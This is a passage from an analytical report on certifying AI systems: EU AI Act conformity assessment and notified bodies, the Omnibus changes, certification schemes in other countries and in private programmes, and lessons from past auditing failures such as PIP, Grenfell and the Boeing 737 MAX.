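Once the standards are available, the company will no longer need the notified body, although the risk to visitors will be the same. The reasoning is that a detailed standard leaves less to judgement, and this is true of the method for counting errors. But an outside assessor also checks whether the company followed the method, and that check is just as useful when a standard exists.

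If the customer is a police force or an immigration or asylum authority, the company cannot choose its notified body. Instead, the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the rules for products on sale, acts as the notified body. The Omnibus added another special case for companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model, or put AI into a very large online platform or search engine. With some exceptions, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment these systems need. It has to delegate the work to notified bodies, which charge the provider.

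### AI inside regulated products

The product laws in Section A of Annex I mostly take their assessment procedures from the eight modules in Decision 768/2008/EC. Some modules cover a product's design, some its production and some both.

| Module | What happens |
|---|---|
| A | The manufacturer checks design and production itself |
| B | A notified body examines the design, usually with a specimen |
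| C | The manufacturer checks that its products match the type examined under B |
| D | A notified body audits the quality system for production |
| E | A notified body audits the quality system for final inspection and testing |
| F | A notified body checks the finished products, individually or by sample |
| G | A notified body examines a single unit |
| H | A notified body audits the quality system for design, production and testing |

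Several modules have variants. C2, for example, is C plus random outside checks of finished products, and H1 is H plus an examination of the design. The manufacturer of a firefighter's breathing mask has to combine B with either C2 or D. In both cases, a notified body examines the mask's design. It then spot-checks masks under C2 or audits the factory under D.

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps these options for the whole act in a table, with procedures in the rows and product categories in the columns. The table shows which procedures, or combinations of them, each category may use. All four authors work for DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, so they know the system well but may be inclined to favour outside assessment.

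Jacobs and colleagues found that each of the eight modules is available for at least some products. Medical devices have their own procedures. Annex VII closely resembles H1, because in both a notified body examines the organisation and the design. But few product laws offer H1, and the only ones Jacobs and colleagues name are those on lifts and cableways. Legislators chose the other procedures for physical products, mostly before anyone had considered putting AI in them.

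The AI Act's risk classes also depend on these laws. If a product law does not require a third-party assessment, AI in that product is not high-risk under Article 6(1), whatever the AI does. For example, the manufacturer of a small boat for sheltered waters may assess it without a third party, so software that steers the boat away from swimmers would fall outside the high-risk rules. The EU reasonably relied on existing procedures to spare manufacturers two assessments of one product, but according to the Act's preamble, product laws do not deal with risks specific to AI.

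Some product laws, such as the one on toys, require a third party only if the manufacturer has not followed harmonised standards. Read literally, Article 6(1) would not make AI in such a product high-risk when the manufacturer follows the standards. Jacobs and colleagues argue against this reading because it would make part of Article 43 pointless, and the Omnibus seems to support them. Its preamble describes high-risk AI in products whose manufacturers rely on standards instead of a notified body. These manufacturers can still do this only if they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

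Custom-made medical devices fall into a more serious gap. Medical device law exempts most of them from outside assessment, even in its highest risk class, unless they are implants. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software for diagnosis or treatment whose errors could kill a patient. Because no third party has to assess this software, Article 6(1) does not classify it as high-risk, so the AI Act's requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight do not apply through that article. Jacobs and colleagues think the legislators overlooked this. The gap may be narrow, since a custom-made device is made for a particular patient and most medical software serves many patients. The Omnibus added three paragraphs to Article 6 but did not close the gap.

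### How the Omnibus changed product assessments

The original Article 43 gave notified bodies the right to examine the data, tests and model of AI in a regulated product, but did not require an audit of the organisation unless the product law did. Suppose the breathing mask contains AI that warns the wearer of dangerous gas, and the manufacturer chooses B with C2. A notified body would have examined the mask and later spot-checked other masks, but no outsider would have had to check how the company updates the AI or handles reports of missed warnings.

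The Commission's Omnibus proposal added the audit but removed the product checks. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would create the opposite problem. Under Module H, which some boat manufacturers can choose, a notified body could have audited the company without testing its AI.

The EU adopted a different text, which requires both. Article 43(3), as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, now applies Annex VII's rules on assessing and monitoring the quality system and its rules on access to data, further tests and access to the model. The preamble calls this a "technical correction", but it is more than that, because the mask manufacturer will now face an audit as well as an examination of the mask. Article 43(3) still lets manufacturers rely on standards alone where their product law allows it. The change probably makes little difference to manufacturers who do so,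 because no notified body takes part.

The Commission can also still loosen the rules. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where manufacturers may skip particular AI Act requirements because a product law already protects people equally well. These may include the requirement for a quality management system, so whether the audits remain mandatory for every product will depend partly on how strictly the Commission judges whether the protection is equal.

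The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so the procedures shown in the machinery columns of Jacobs and colleagues' table no longer apply under Article 43. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, including the ones on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to gain a presumption of conformity.

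The Machinery Regulation already requires third-party assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A manufacturer might argue that a component does not evolve if its weights are fixed before sale. Even where the rule clearly applies, the manufacturer can choose modules B and C, which involve no outside audit of the organisation. The new Article 43(3) would have closed this gap, but it no longer covers machinery. The Commission's new power concerns the safety requirements and does not clearly cover the choice of modules, so the gap could remain for industrial robots after the EU has closed it for lifts.

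### Letting companies assess themselves

Outside biometrics, every provider of an Annex III system uses internal control. The practical argument for this is that outside assessment costs money and there are few assessors. The Omnibus's preamble says that slow national preparations had added to the burden of compliance, and that keeping the original start date would have risked a significant rise in costs. This is only indirect evidence, because the preamble gives no figures and these were reasons for a delay, not for self-assessment. Still, the new list of codes that defines what notified bodies may assess covers biometrics but none of the other seven areas of Annex III, so if the act required notified bodies to assess all hiring software now, none would be designated to do it.

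The drawback is weak independence, because the company chooses the acceptance threshold, runs the test and decides whether it has passed. Verma and colleagues found that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible. Jacobs and colleagues add that internal control has no equivalent of the periodic audits in Annex VII, so the company checks its quality system only once. A notified body is not fully independent either, since the company picks and pays it, which legal scholars have criticised.

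Self-assessment is also riskier when the people affected cannot see the mistakes. If the stadium system wrongly flags a visitor, the visitor knows at once, and the steward can compare their face with the photograph. A rejected job applicant rarely learns that software misjudged them, so complaints are less likely to expose a flawed assessment. On that reasoning, hiring software needs an outside assessor at least as much as the stadium system does.

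Self-assessment is therefore a reasonable start but a poor permanent arrangement for uses such as hiring. Article 43 allows the Commission to extend Annex VII to the other areas without a new law, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. But assessors have little reason to build that capacity before anyone has to use them, so the Commission may have to announce the requirement some years ahead.

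### What the CE marking does for the provider

After either procedure, the provider applies the CE marking and can sell the system throughout the EU. The marking indicates that the system meets the requirements of the AI Act and of any other EU law that provides for the marking. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the marking, which is otherwise the same. Hiring software will usually have no number, because its provider assesses it without a notified body.

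The marking gives access to the market, but Jacobs and colleagues point out that it does not protect the provider against product liability. They add that in many cases a completed assessment does not show that a system meets every mandatory safety requirement. If the breathing mask fails to warn a firefighter of gas, its manufacturer can offer the certificate and test results as evidence that the mask was safe, but a court can still find the mask defective. The same documents could help the firefighter's case if they show that nobody tested the mask in smoke.

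## Certification in other countries and in private schemes

Outside the EU, few laws require a company to have its AI system assessed before selling it. Most national programmes are voluntary, and private organisations have started selling their own certificates. These schemes differ in who sets the requirements, who assesses the system, who supervises the assessor and what the company gains by passing.

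| Scheme | Who sets the requirements | Who assesses | Who supervises the assessor | What a good result changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK roadmap | Existing standards; a consortium is working on rules for assessors | Private firms | Mostly nobody yet | Nothing in law |
| Singapore's AI Verify | A government agency and its foundation | The company or a testing firm | Nobody | Nothing in law |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Private certifiers, with state support | Private certifiers | The act names nobody | Priority in some public purchasing |
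| China's filing rules | The state | The provider or a hired assessor, then the regulator | The regulator | Permission to launch |
| California's SB 813 | Verification organisations propose their own methods | The same organisations | A state agency | Evidence in a lawsuit |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | Congress | Licensed verification organisations | The federal government | Compliance with a legal duty |
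| AIUC-1, for AI agents | A private company | The company and its accredited auditors | The company | Access to insurance |

### The United Kingdom

The UK government is starting with the people who check AI. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published on 3 September, uses "assurance" to cover testing, auditing and similar checks. ICAEW (2025), a professional body for accountants, reports that the roadmap sets out three ways to control the quality of this work: certifying individual assessors, certifying their methods, or accrediting the firms they work for.

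BCS, the British professional body for computing, says the plan is to establish a profession with a code of ethics and form a consortium to shape its registrations and certifications. PwC's *AI assurance and live testing* adds that the code will be voluntary and that the government will map what information assessors need from the companies they check. Starting with the assessors makes sense while the technical standards are unfinished, but without an agreed test, even well-qualified assessors may reach different decisions, as may the EU's notified bodies.

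The consortium's main roles were settled by June 2026. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, by the trade association techUK, explains that BCS leads on professional certification, while the National Physical Laboratory and the government's AI Security Institute lead on measurement. techUK itself runs the industry advisory group. UKAS has been developing accreditation for the bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. None of this requires a British company to have its AI checked, though techUK reports that some investors now ask for assurance evidence and that insurers take it into account.

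The UK government hopes the AI assurance market will grow from about £1 billion to almost £19 billion in ten years, according to MLex's *UK publishes third-party AI assurance policy* (2025). Market size is a poor measure of success, because a firm that approves every system adds as much to it as a strict firm does.

### Singapore, South Korea and China

Singapore's government launched its AI Verify testing software in 2022 and made it freely available a year later. A company answers questions about its processes, runs technical tests for properties such as fairness and robustness, and receives a report. AI Verify has no pass mark and does not guarantee that a system is safe, so the report is not a certificate. In a 2025 pilot, the foundation that maintains the software paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Participants found that testers often had to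 design tests and data for the particular use because general benchmarks did not fit it. Singapore turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, gives certificates some commercial value. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, which can seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights, must make an effort to get it verified or certified beforehand. The government may support the private bodies that verify and certify, and public bodies must give priority to certified products when they buy high-impact AI. A duty to make an effort is hard to enforce, so the purchasing rule will probably influence companies more. That rule would matter to the stadium company if a city, rather than a football club, owned the stadium.

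China's main check is a filing with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. A company must complete a security assessment and make this filing before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Technical requirements from 2024, which a later national standard builds on, set the kind of numerical thresholds that the EU's AI Act leaves open. In a sample of at least 1,000 test questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable, and the service must refuse at least 95% of the questions that it should refuse. Many of the listed risks concern political content, so a high score is weak evidence that the service is accurate or safe in other ways.

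By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing. The filing works as a permit because the regulator decides whether a service may launch. Chinese companies can also buy certificates to standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, but these do not replace the filing.

### California's SB 813

The United States has no general system for certifying AI. It has narrower laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which cover the most capable models, and New York City's bias audit law for hiring software. Several states and members of Congress have instead tried to create a class of approved private assessors, usually called independent verification organisations. California was the first to pass such a law, SB 813.

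The first version of the bill, from March 2025, was much stronger. The state's Attorney General would have designated private certifiers for three years at a time. If a certified AI system injured somebody or damaged property, the certificate would have been an affirmative defence, so the claimant would have lost the case even if the defendant had been careless. The defence excluded only intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield".

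The certifiers would have had little supervision. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an analysis of that version, notes that the Attorney General would have had to designate at least one certifier and could not have modified its plan. Each certifier would have audited its own independence. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, thought that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify.

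If the stadium company had sold its certified system in California, and a visitor had fallen and broken an arm while running from stewards after a false alert, the first version of the bill would have prevented the visitor from winning damages for mere carelessness from either the company or the stadium's operator. Amendments agreed in April 2025 protected only the developer, and replaced the defence with a presumption of due care that the visitor could overcome with evidence. A negligence claimant normally has to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption might not have helped the company much. In January 2026 the presumption was also removed from the bill.

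Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), provides only that an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. In the visitor's case, the court would weigh the audit with the other evidence. The law neither requires companies to hire a verification organisation nor creates a state certificate for AI systems.

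It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria for choosing verification organisations and the procedures for suspending them. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the office of state senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary and flexible. Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. CIO Dive reports that it creates a state registry of AI auditors.

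Late amendments weakened the law. One draft would have set up a seven-member commission to write standards, including an "advanced" safety standard for systems that go well beyond the legal minimum. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to do this for every industry, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). The final law has working groups instead. The definition of the audits covered by the law also changed. It earlier referred to whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety and reliability, but the final version refers to the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A verification organisation must still know how to assess an AI system's risks, but an audit under the law could concentrate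 on the company's procedures.

The law lets verification organisations charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Independence can be harder to protect when an assessor needs help it cannot afford. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

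### Should a certificate protect a company in court?

Supporters of legal protection argue that companies need an incentive to seek certification because it is voluntary. An assessment costs money and may uncover faults that a company would rather not have on record, and the company can still sell its product without one. If a certificate reduces the risk of losing a lawsuit, careful companies have a reason to apply, and they know in advance what they have to do to count as careful. A group of academics and civil society experts who supported the 2025 bill added that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies to keep up. They expected independent experts to set strong standards while remaining accountable to the government.

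The Senate committee mainly objected that the bill would have removed liability, which gives companies a reason to be careful. It gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not have held either the company or the developer liable. The bill would also have encouraged companies not to look for dangers, since a company that knew of none could hardly be accused of intending harm. The committee also feared that certifiers competing for clients would lower their standards.

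The value of this bargain depends on how well the certifier checks. If five careless companies apply for certificates and the certifier catches four, only the fifth company's victims are left without a claim. If it catches just one, the victims of the other four are. Lawsuits also tend to arise where a system has failed, which is where the certifier is most likely to have missed something, so complete immunity would apply most often where the certificate was least reliable.

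The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, pointed out that courts can already consider a company's compliance with good standards. The final law largely adopts this approach. It seems the right choice for certifiers with no track record, but it gives companies little legal reason to buy an audit. The committee thought the trust of customers and public buyers might be enough incentive, but nobody can test that until the first verification organisations start work.

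Business groups also opposed the 2025 bill, although it offered their members protection. The Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill's criteria were vague and that it left industry out of the certifying organisations. The trade association TechNet wanted California to use the work of established standards bodies such as ISO.

### Bills in Congress and Virginia

The federal FRONTIER Act would make outside assessment compulsory for a few companies. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced the bill on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). According to BillTrack50, licensed verification organisations would assess whether the very largest developers adequately reduce catastrophic risks. The act would also override state laws that impose new duties on developers in areas such as auditing. SB 813 would probably survive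 because it imposes no such duties.

Fathom supports the federal bill because it would license competing organisations, let them improve their methods and allow the government to revoke a licence when an organisation's work proves unreliable. The power to revoke licences partly addresses the worry about a race to lower standards, but the government can use it only after somebody notices the bad work, which could be too late for catastrophic risks. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that an earlier draft, from June 2026, would also have shielded the verification organisations themselves from liability. Such a shield could help small assessors enter the market without fear that one missed fault will bankrupt them, but it would also remove one of the few penalties for careless checking.

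OpenAI has endorsed the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

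Virginia has moved more slowly. The bill summarised in VPAP's *HB797* (2026) would have licensed verification organisations through a state technology agency, but the law in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) only orders a study of whether such a framework is feasible, with a report due by 1 November 2026.

### AIUC-1 and insurance

Insurance could make a certificate worth buying without any new law. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Fortune (2025) reported that it planned to develop insurance, audits and certification for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as answering customers or making bookings.

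AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, covers problems such as invented answers and hidden instructions that cause an agent to misbehave. LRQA, an assessment company that works with AIUC, says certified companies undergo an audit of their policies, controls and technical safeguards, as well as thousands of simulated attacks every quarter. A buyer should also ask how many attacks succeeded and whether the testers tried new kinds, because an agent can withstand thousands of familiar attacks and still fail against an unfamiliar one.

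Early adopters include the software companies UiPath and Intercom, and ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that ElevenLabs was the first company to obtain an insurance policy backed by the certificate. The policy covers what its voice agents do when customers use them. Since June 2026, certified companies already listed in the Cloud Security Alliance's registry of security assessments have also been able to show an AIUC-1 mark there (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

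AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, while accredited auditors collect evidence and write reports. Critics see a conflict of interest, because a company that earns money from each certified customer has a reason to approve too many. They compare AIUC to the credit rating agencies that took fees from the issuers they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses.

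This answer works well for losses that the insurance covers, but less well for harm that the policy excludes or that exceeds its limit, and for victims who never claim. An insurer can also make up for a weak check by charging a higher premium. Buyers should therefore read the policy as well as the certificate, since AIUC has the strongest reason to look for the faults it would have to pay for.

### Hospitals, and whether certified systems do better

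In the US, the Joint Commission, a private non-profit that already accredits or certifies more than 22,000 health care organisations, has moved into AI. In June 2025 it partnered with the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, and in September they published guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance has seven elements, including a governance structure, checks for bias, continuing quality monitoring and confidential reporting of incidents. The two organisations planned to follow it with playbooks and a voluntary certification.

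The planned certificate, like one to ISO/IEC 42001, would cover how an organisation manages its AI, not the products it uses. It is therefore worth a hospital checking whether a tool works for its own patients, which it is well placed to do.

None of these schemes appears to have published evidence that certified AI systems cause less harm than uncertified ones. Such evidence would be hard to interpret because careful companies are probably more likely to apply, so a lower rate of incidents might only reflect the care they already took. Insurance claims could eventually help, but AIUC would also need figures for similar uncertified agents.

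Hospital accreditation is much older, and its record gives some reason for caution. In a 2018 article in the medical journal BMJ, Lam and colleagues compared US hospitals accredited by private organisations, mostly the Joint Commission, with hospitals that state agencies had inspected. Patients at the accredited hospitals were not significantly less likely to die within 30 days, and only slightly less likely to need readmission. Both groups had passed an outside inspection, so the comparison cannot show how hospitals would perform without one.

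## Choosing and supervising the certification body

A company that needs a notified body or wants a private certificate has to find an assessor that understands its system. The people who rely on the certificate also need the assessor to be free to refuse certification.

### What each standard qualifies a body to do

A body usually shows its competence through accreditation, in which an accreditor checks it against a standard for the kind of work it does. Jacobs and colleagues list four such standards relevant to the AI Act.

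| Standard | Who it is for | What such a body could do for the stadium system | What it is not qualified to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Measure how often the software flags the wrong visitor | Audit the company or issue a certificate |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Examine the installed cameras and software and judge whether they meet the requirements | Assess the quality management system |
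| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Audit how the company handles data, updates and complaints | Assess the software itself |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Review the technical evidence and certify the system | Certify the company's management system on its own |

Neither the EU nor the member states have decided which standard applies to bodies that carry out Annex VII assessments. European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, recommends ISO/IEC 17065 on the grounds that assessors examine the technical documentation as well as auditing the quality system, which makes the assessment product certification. The recommendation is not binding, but it makes Germany and Portugal less likely to accredit their assessors for different skills.

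A certifier under ISO/IEC 17065 does not need its own laboratory. It can outsource tests and audits, but that work must meet the relevant parts of the other three standards.

A certification body qualified only to audit management systems could miss serious faults, such as an overlap between the stadium company's training and test photographs. Its auditor could confirm that the company has a procedure for choosing test photographs and that the right people signed the forms. Finding the overlap takes somebody who knows to look for it and can compare two large sets of images.

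For some regulated products, such as certain boats, EA recommends ISO/IEC 17021-1 but adds that the auditors must know enough about the product to make professional judgements about its requirements. Jacobs and colleagues consider this adequate. It will work for AI only if accreditors read "product" to include the software, since an expert on boat hulls may know nothing about machine learning.

A company choosing an assessor should ask who will do the work and what similar systems they have tested, as well as which standard the body meets. Accreditors can go further by watching an assessment or comparing laboratories' results. For face recognition, an accreditor could send five laboratories the same software and the same photographs. If four measured an error rate of about 0.1% and the fifth measured 0.02%, the accreditor would ask the fifth to explain the difference.

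### How a member state designates a notified body

An accredited body can issue certificates under Annex VII only if a member state has also designated it under Articles 28 to 39 of the AI Act. Osborne Clarke reproduces these articles with the 2026 amendments.

The body applies to the notifying authority of the country where it is established. It describes the procedures and types of AI system for which it claims to be competent, and attaches its accreditation certificate if it has one. The authority, or the national accreditation body on its behalf, checks the application. If the body qualifies, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the body is accredited and two months if it relies on other evidence. The body can start work if nobody objects. Otherwise, the Commission consults those involved and decides.

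Two weeks is too short to investigate a laboratory in another country, so the other governments will in practice have to trust the accreditation.

Article 31 sets out what a notified body needs:

- **Independence.** It must be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system.
- **No conflicting work.** The body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, although the body may use a system it has assessed if its own operations need it. Consultancy that could compromise its judgement is also forbidden.
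- **Staff.** It must always have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant AI systems and data.
- **Insurance.** It must have liability insurance, unless the state accepts the liability or carries out the assessment itself.

The ban on consultancy clearly covers an assessor who offers to retrain the face matcher for a fee. It is less clear how the ban applies when an assessor refuses a certificate, because Annex VII requires the assessor to give detailed reasons, and a good explanation of why a system failed is also advice on how to fix it.

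A notified body can subcontract work if the provider agrees, but the body remains fully responsible for that work, and its own staff must be able to judge what the subcontractor did. This stops a body from winning a contract on the strength of outside experts whose reports its own staff can't assess.

Under Decision 768/2008/EC, the EU's template for product laws, the pay of a certification body's managers and assessors must not depend on how many assessments they carry out or on the results. The AI Act left this rule out of Article 31. The Act's general duty of impartiality probably rules out a bonus for each certificate, but an explicit ban would be easier to enforce.

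To reduce paperwork, the Omnibus lets a body that already assesses lifts or medical devices apply once and be assessed once for both the AI Act and the product law, but only where the product law provides for this. The body's designation under the AI Act then covers all the product laws in Section A of Annex I for which it is designated.

The notifying authority must investigate if it has good reason to think that a body no longer meets the requirements. It can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, which also affects the certificates the body has issued. The Commission can investigate too. If it finds that a body does not qualify, it asks the member state to act. If the state doesn't, the Commission can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation itself. This power matters because a body in one country can certify systems for the whole EU, while its own government may be reluctant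 to close down a local employer.

Notified bodies must also tell one another when they refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate. A company that has failed with one body can still apply to another, but the second body should know about the refusal. The rule does not stop a company from asking around informally and applying only to the body that sounds most lenient.

### How many bodies can assess AI

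The rules on notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Parliament, and member states had to name their authorities by the same date. Many missed the deadline. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine member states had designated both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority by 17 June 2026, another 12 had appointed one of the two, announced their choice or had a law pending, and six had designated neither. A country without a notifying authority cannot designate any notified bodies.

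Probably no body has a full designation under the AI Act yet. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, said after the Omnibus deal that designation could begin only once the EU and the member states had adopted implementing rules, perhaps in early 2027. A provider can check this on the list that the Commission must publish and keep up to date under Article 35 of the Act. The list must also show what each body may assess, which matters at least as much to the stadium company as how many bodies are listed.

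Bodies already notified under laws such as those on lifts and medical devices can temporarily assess the AI requirements for those products too, provided that the authorities have checked their independence and competence against the relevant parts of Article 31. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in regulated products start to apply. There is no such arrangement for biometrics, because no earlier product law covered software that identifies people. If the standards are late, the stadium company will need a newly designated body before December 2027.

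The medical device industry shows how long it can take to build certification capacity. According to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), the number of notified bodies designated under the current medical device rules rose from 18 in 2020 to 52 in 2025, with only two added in the last year. Manufacturers also have less choice than the number of bodies suggests. Of the 41 bodies that answered, two had each issued more than 1,000 certificates under the current rules, while 33 had each issued fewer than 300.

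Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB had warned a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" the AI Act. Team-NB later added that late standards would make assessments more complex and that it expected bottlenecks near the deadline. Team-NB has an interest in giving this warning because its members would benefit from quicker designation, but the figures from its own industry support it.

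A shortage of certification bodies also weakens supervision. If only two bodies in Europe can assess face recognition, suspending one leaves every provider with the other, and companies may wait months for a certificate. An authority that knows this will probably hesitate to suspend either.

### When the company pays its assessor

Providers usually choose and pay their notified bodies, so a body that refuses too many certificates may lose customers. Even without bribery, an assessor who hopes to be hired again may accept a weak explanation or decide against another week of tests.

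The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in India. In the state of Gujarat, the law required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator and 473 of these plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things together:

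- The regulator assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' reported readings were just below the limit, which suggests that they had not taken measurements at all.

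Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, mostly because the worst polluters made cuts. Some auditors worked in both groups at once, and they reported more honestly under the new rules. The problem was therefore mainly how auditors were hired and paid, and the reports could improve without replacing them with more honest people.

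The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the plants got all of them together. Random assignment might have done little without the repeat measurements, or the repeat measurements might have been enough alone. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because a second team can measure a chimney's true emissions, but two competent assessors could honestly disagree about whether a company's risk management is adequate. The result applies best to the parts of an assessment that somebody else can repeat, such as measuring how often the stadium system flags the wrong visitor.

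Auditing in Gujarat was also unusually bad before the experiment. European notified bodies answer to accreditors, carry insurance and have reputations to protect, so it would be surprising if they were wrong as often as the auditors there. But nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on them, and three well-known failures show that formal supervision doesn't guarantee honest or careful work.

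### PIP: nobody tested the product

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women around the world. For years it filled most of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. The French regulator discovered this in 2010, and PIP's founder later went to prison for fraud.

The notified body for the implants' CE marking was the German company TÜV Rheinland, which had examined the design and audited PIP's quality system. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited the factory eight times, always with advance notice, and never examined the business records or had an implant tested. PIP could therefore show the auditors the right gel and go back to the wrong one after they left.

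Surveillance was the step that failed, because nobody compared the implants on sale with the design that TÜV Rheinland had approved. The EU has since changed its medical device law to require notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits and allows further tests, but does not mention unannounced visits.

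A software company could cheat in the same way by having one version of its software assessed and installing another. This is easier to catch than using the wrong gel, because the notified body can compute a digital fingerprint of the certified file, visit a stadium unannounced and check whether the software running there has the same fingerprint. It would also have to check the match threshold and other settings, which may be in a separate file.

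### Grenfell Tower: the certifier and its accreditor trusted too much

A fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people on 14 June 2017. It spread quickly because the panels on the outside of the building had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. Arconic, which made the panels, had a certificate for them from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private organisation that certifies building products.

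Builders could rivet the panels flat to the wall or fold them into box shapes known as cassettes, the form used on Grenfell Tower. Arconic had test results showing that the cassettes performed much worse in a fire, but did not give these results to the BBA, whose certificate covered both forms.

The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that Arconic had deliberately concealed the danger. It also blamed the BBA for incompetence, for failing to follow its own procedures and for being too willing to accommodate its customers. The inquiry concluded that the BBA had not managed the conflict between attracting clients and being strict with them as a certifier.

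UKAS accredited the BBA. The inquiry found that UKAS's assessments lacked rigour, that it did not always follow up the faults it found, and that it relied too much on the candour of the organisations it assessed.

The BBA reviewed incomplete evidence, and UKAS did not notice how poor the BBA's reviews were. An assessor of an AI system should ask for the results of every test the company has run on it, including the ones that went badly. If the stadium company tested its software at ten stadiums and submitted only the results from the best two, all the figures in its application could be true and the error rate would still be misleading. An accreditor should pick some certificates itself and check the files behind them. Under the AI Act, the notifying authority can demand these files from a notified body, including the provider's own documents.

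### Boeing 737 MAX: the regulator did not hear about the problem

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of its certification work. These employees stay on the manufacturer's payroll but act on the FAA's behalf. The FAA relies on them because it has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, and because the manufacturer's engineers usually know the design best.

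Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down by itself. It relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing made it more powerful during development. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

For example, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, a delay the company considered potentially catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in these roles said they had experienced undue pressure.

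The link between the delegated assessors and the regulator failed. The assessors had the necessary skills and access, but they also needed a way to report bad news to the FAA without risking their careers. The FAA needed staff who knew enough to ask about the changes. At the end of 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over who could act on its behalf and made it illegal for supervisors to interfere with those people's work.

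AI regulators may be tempted by arrangements like Boeing's, because companies employ many of the people who understand the newest systems. Internal control under the AI Act goes further in one respect, since employees who check hiring software for its provider do not act for any authority and so have no regulator to report to while they work.

### What courts have decided about certifiers' liability

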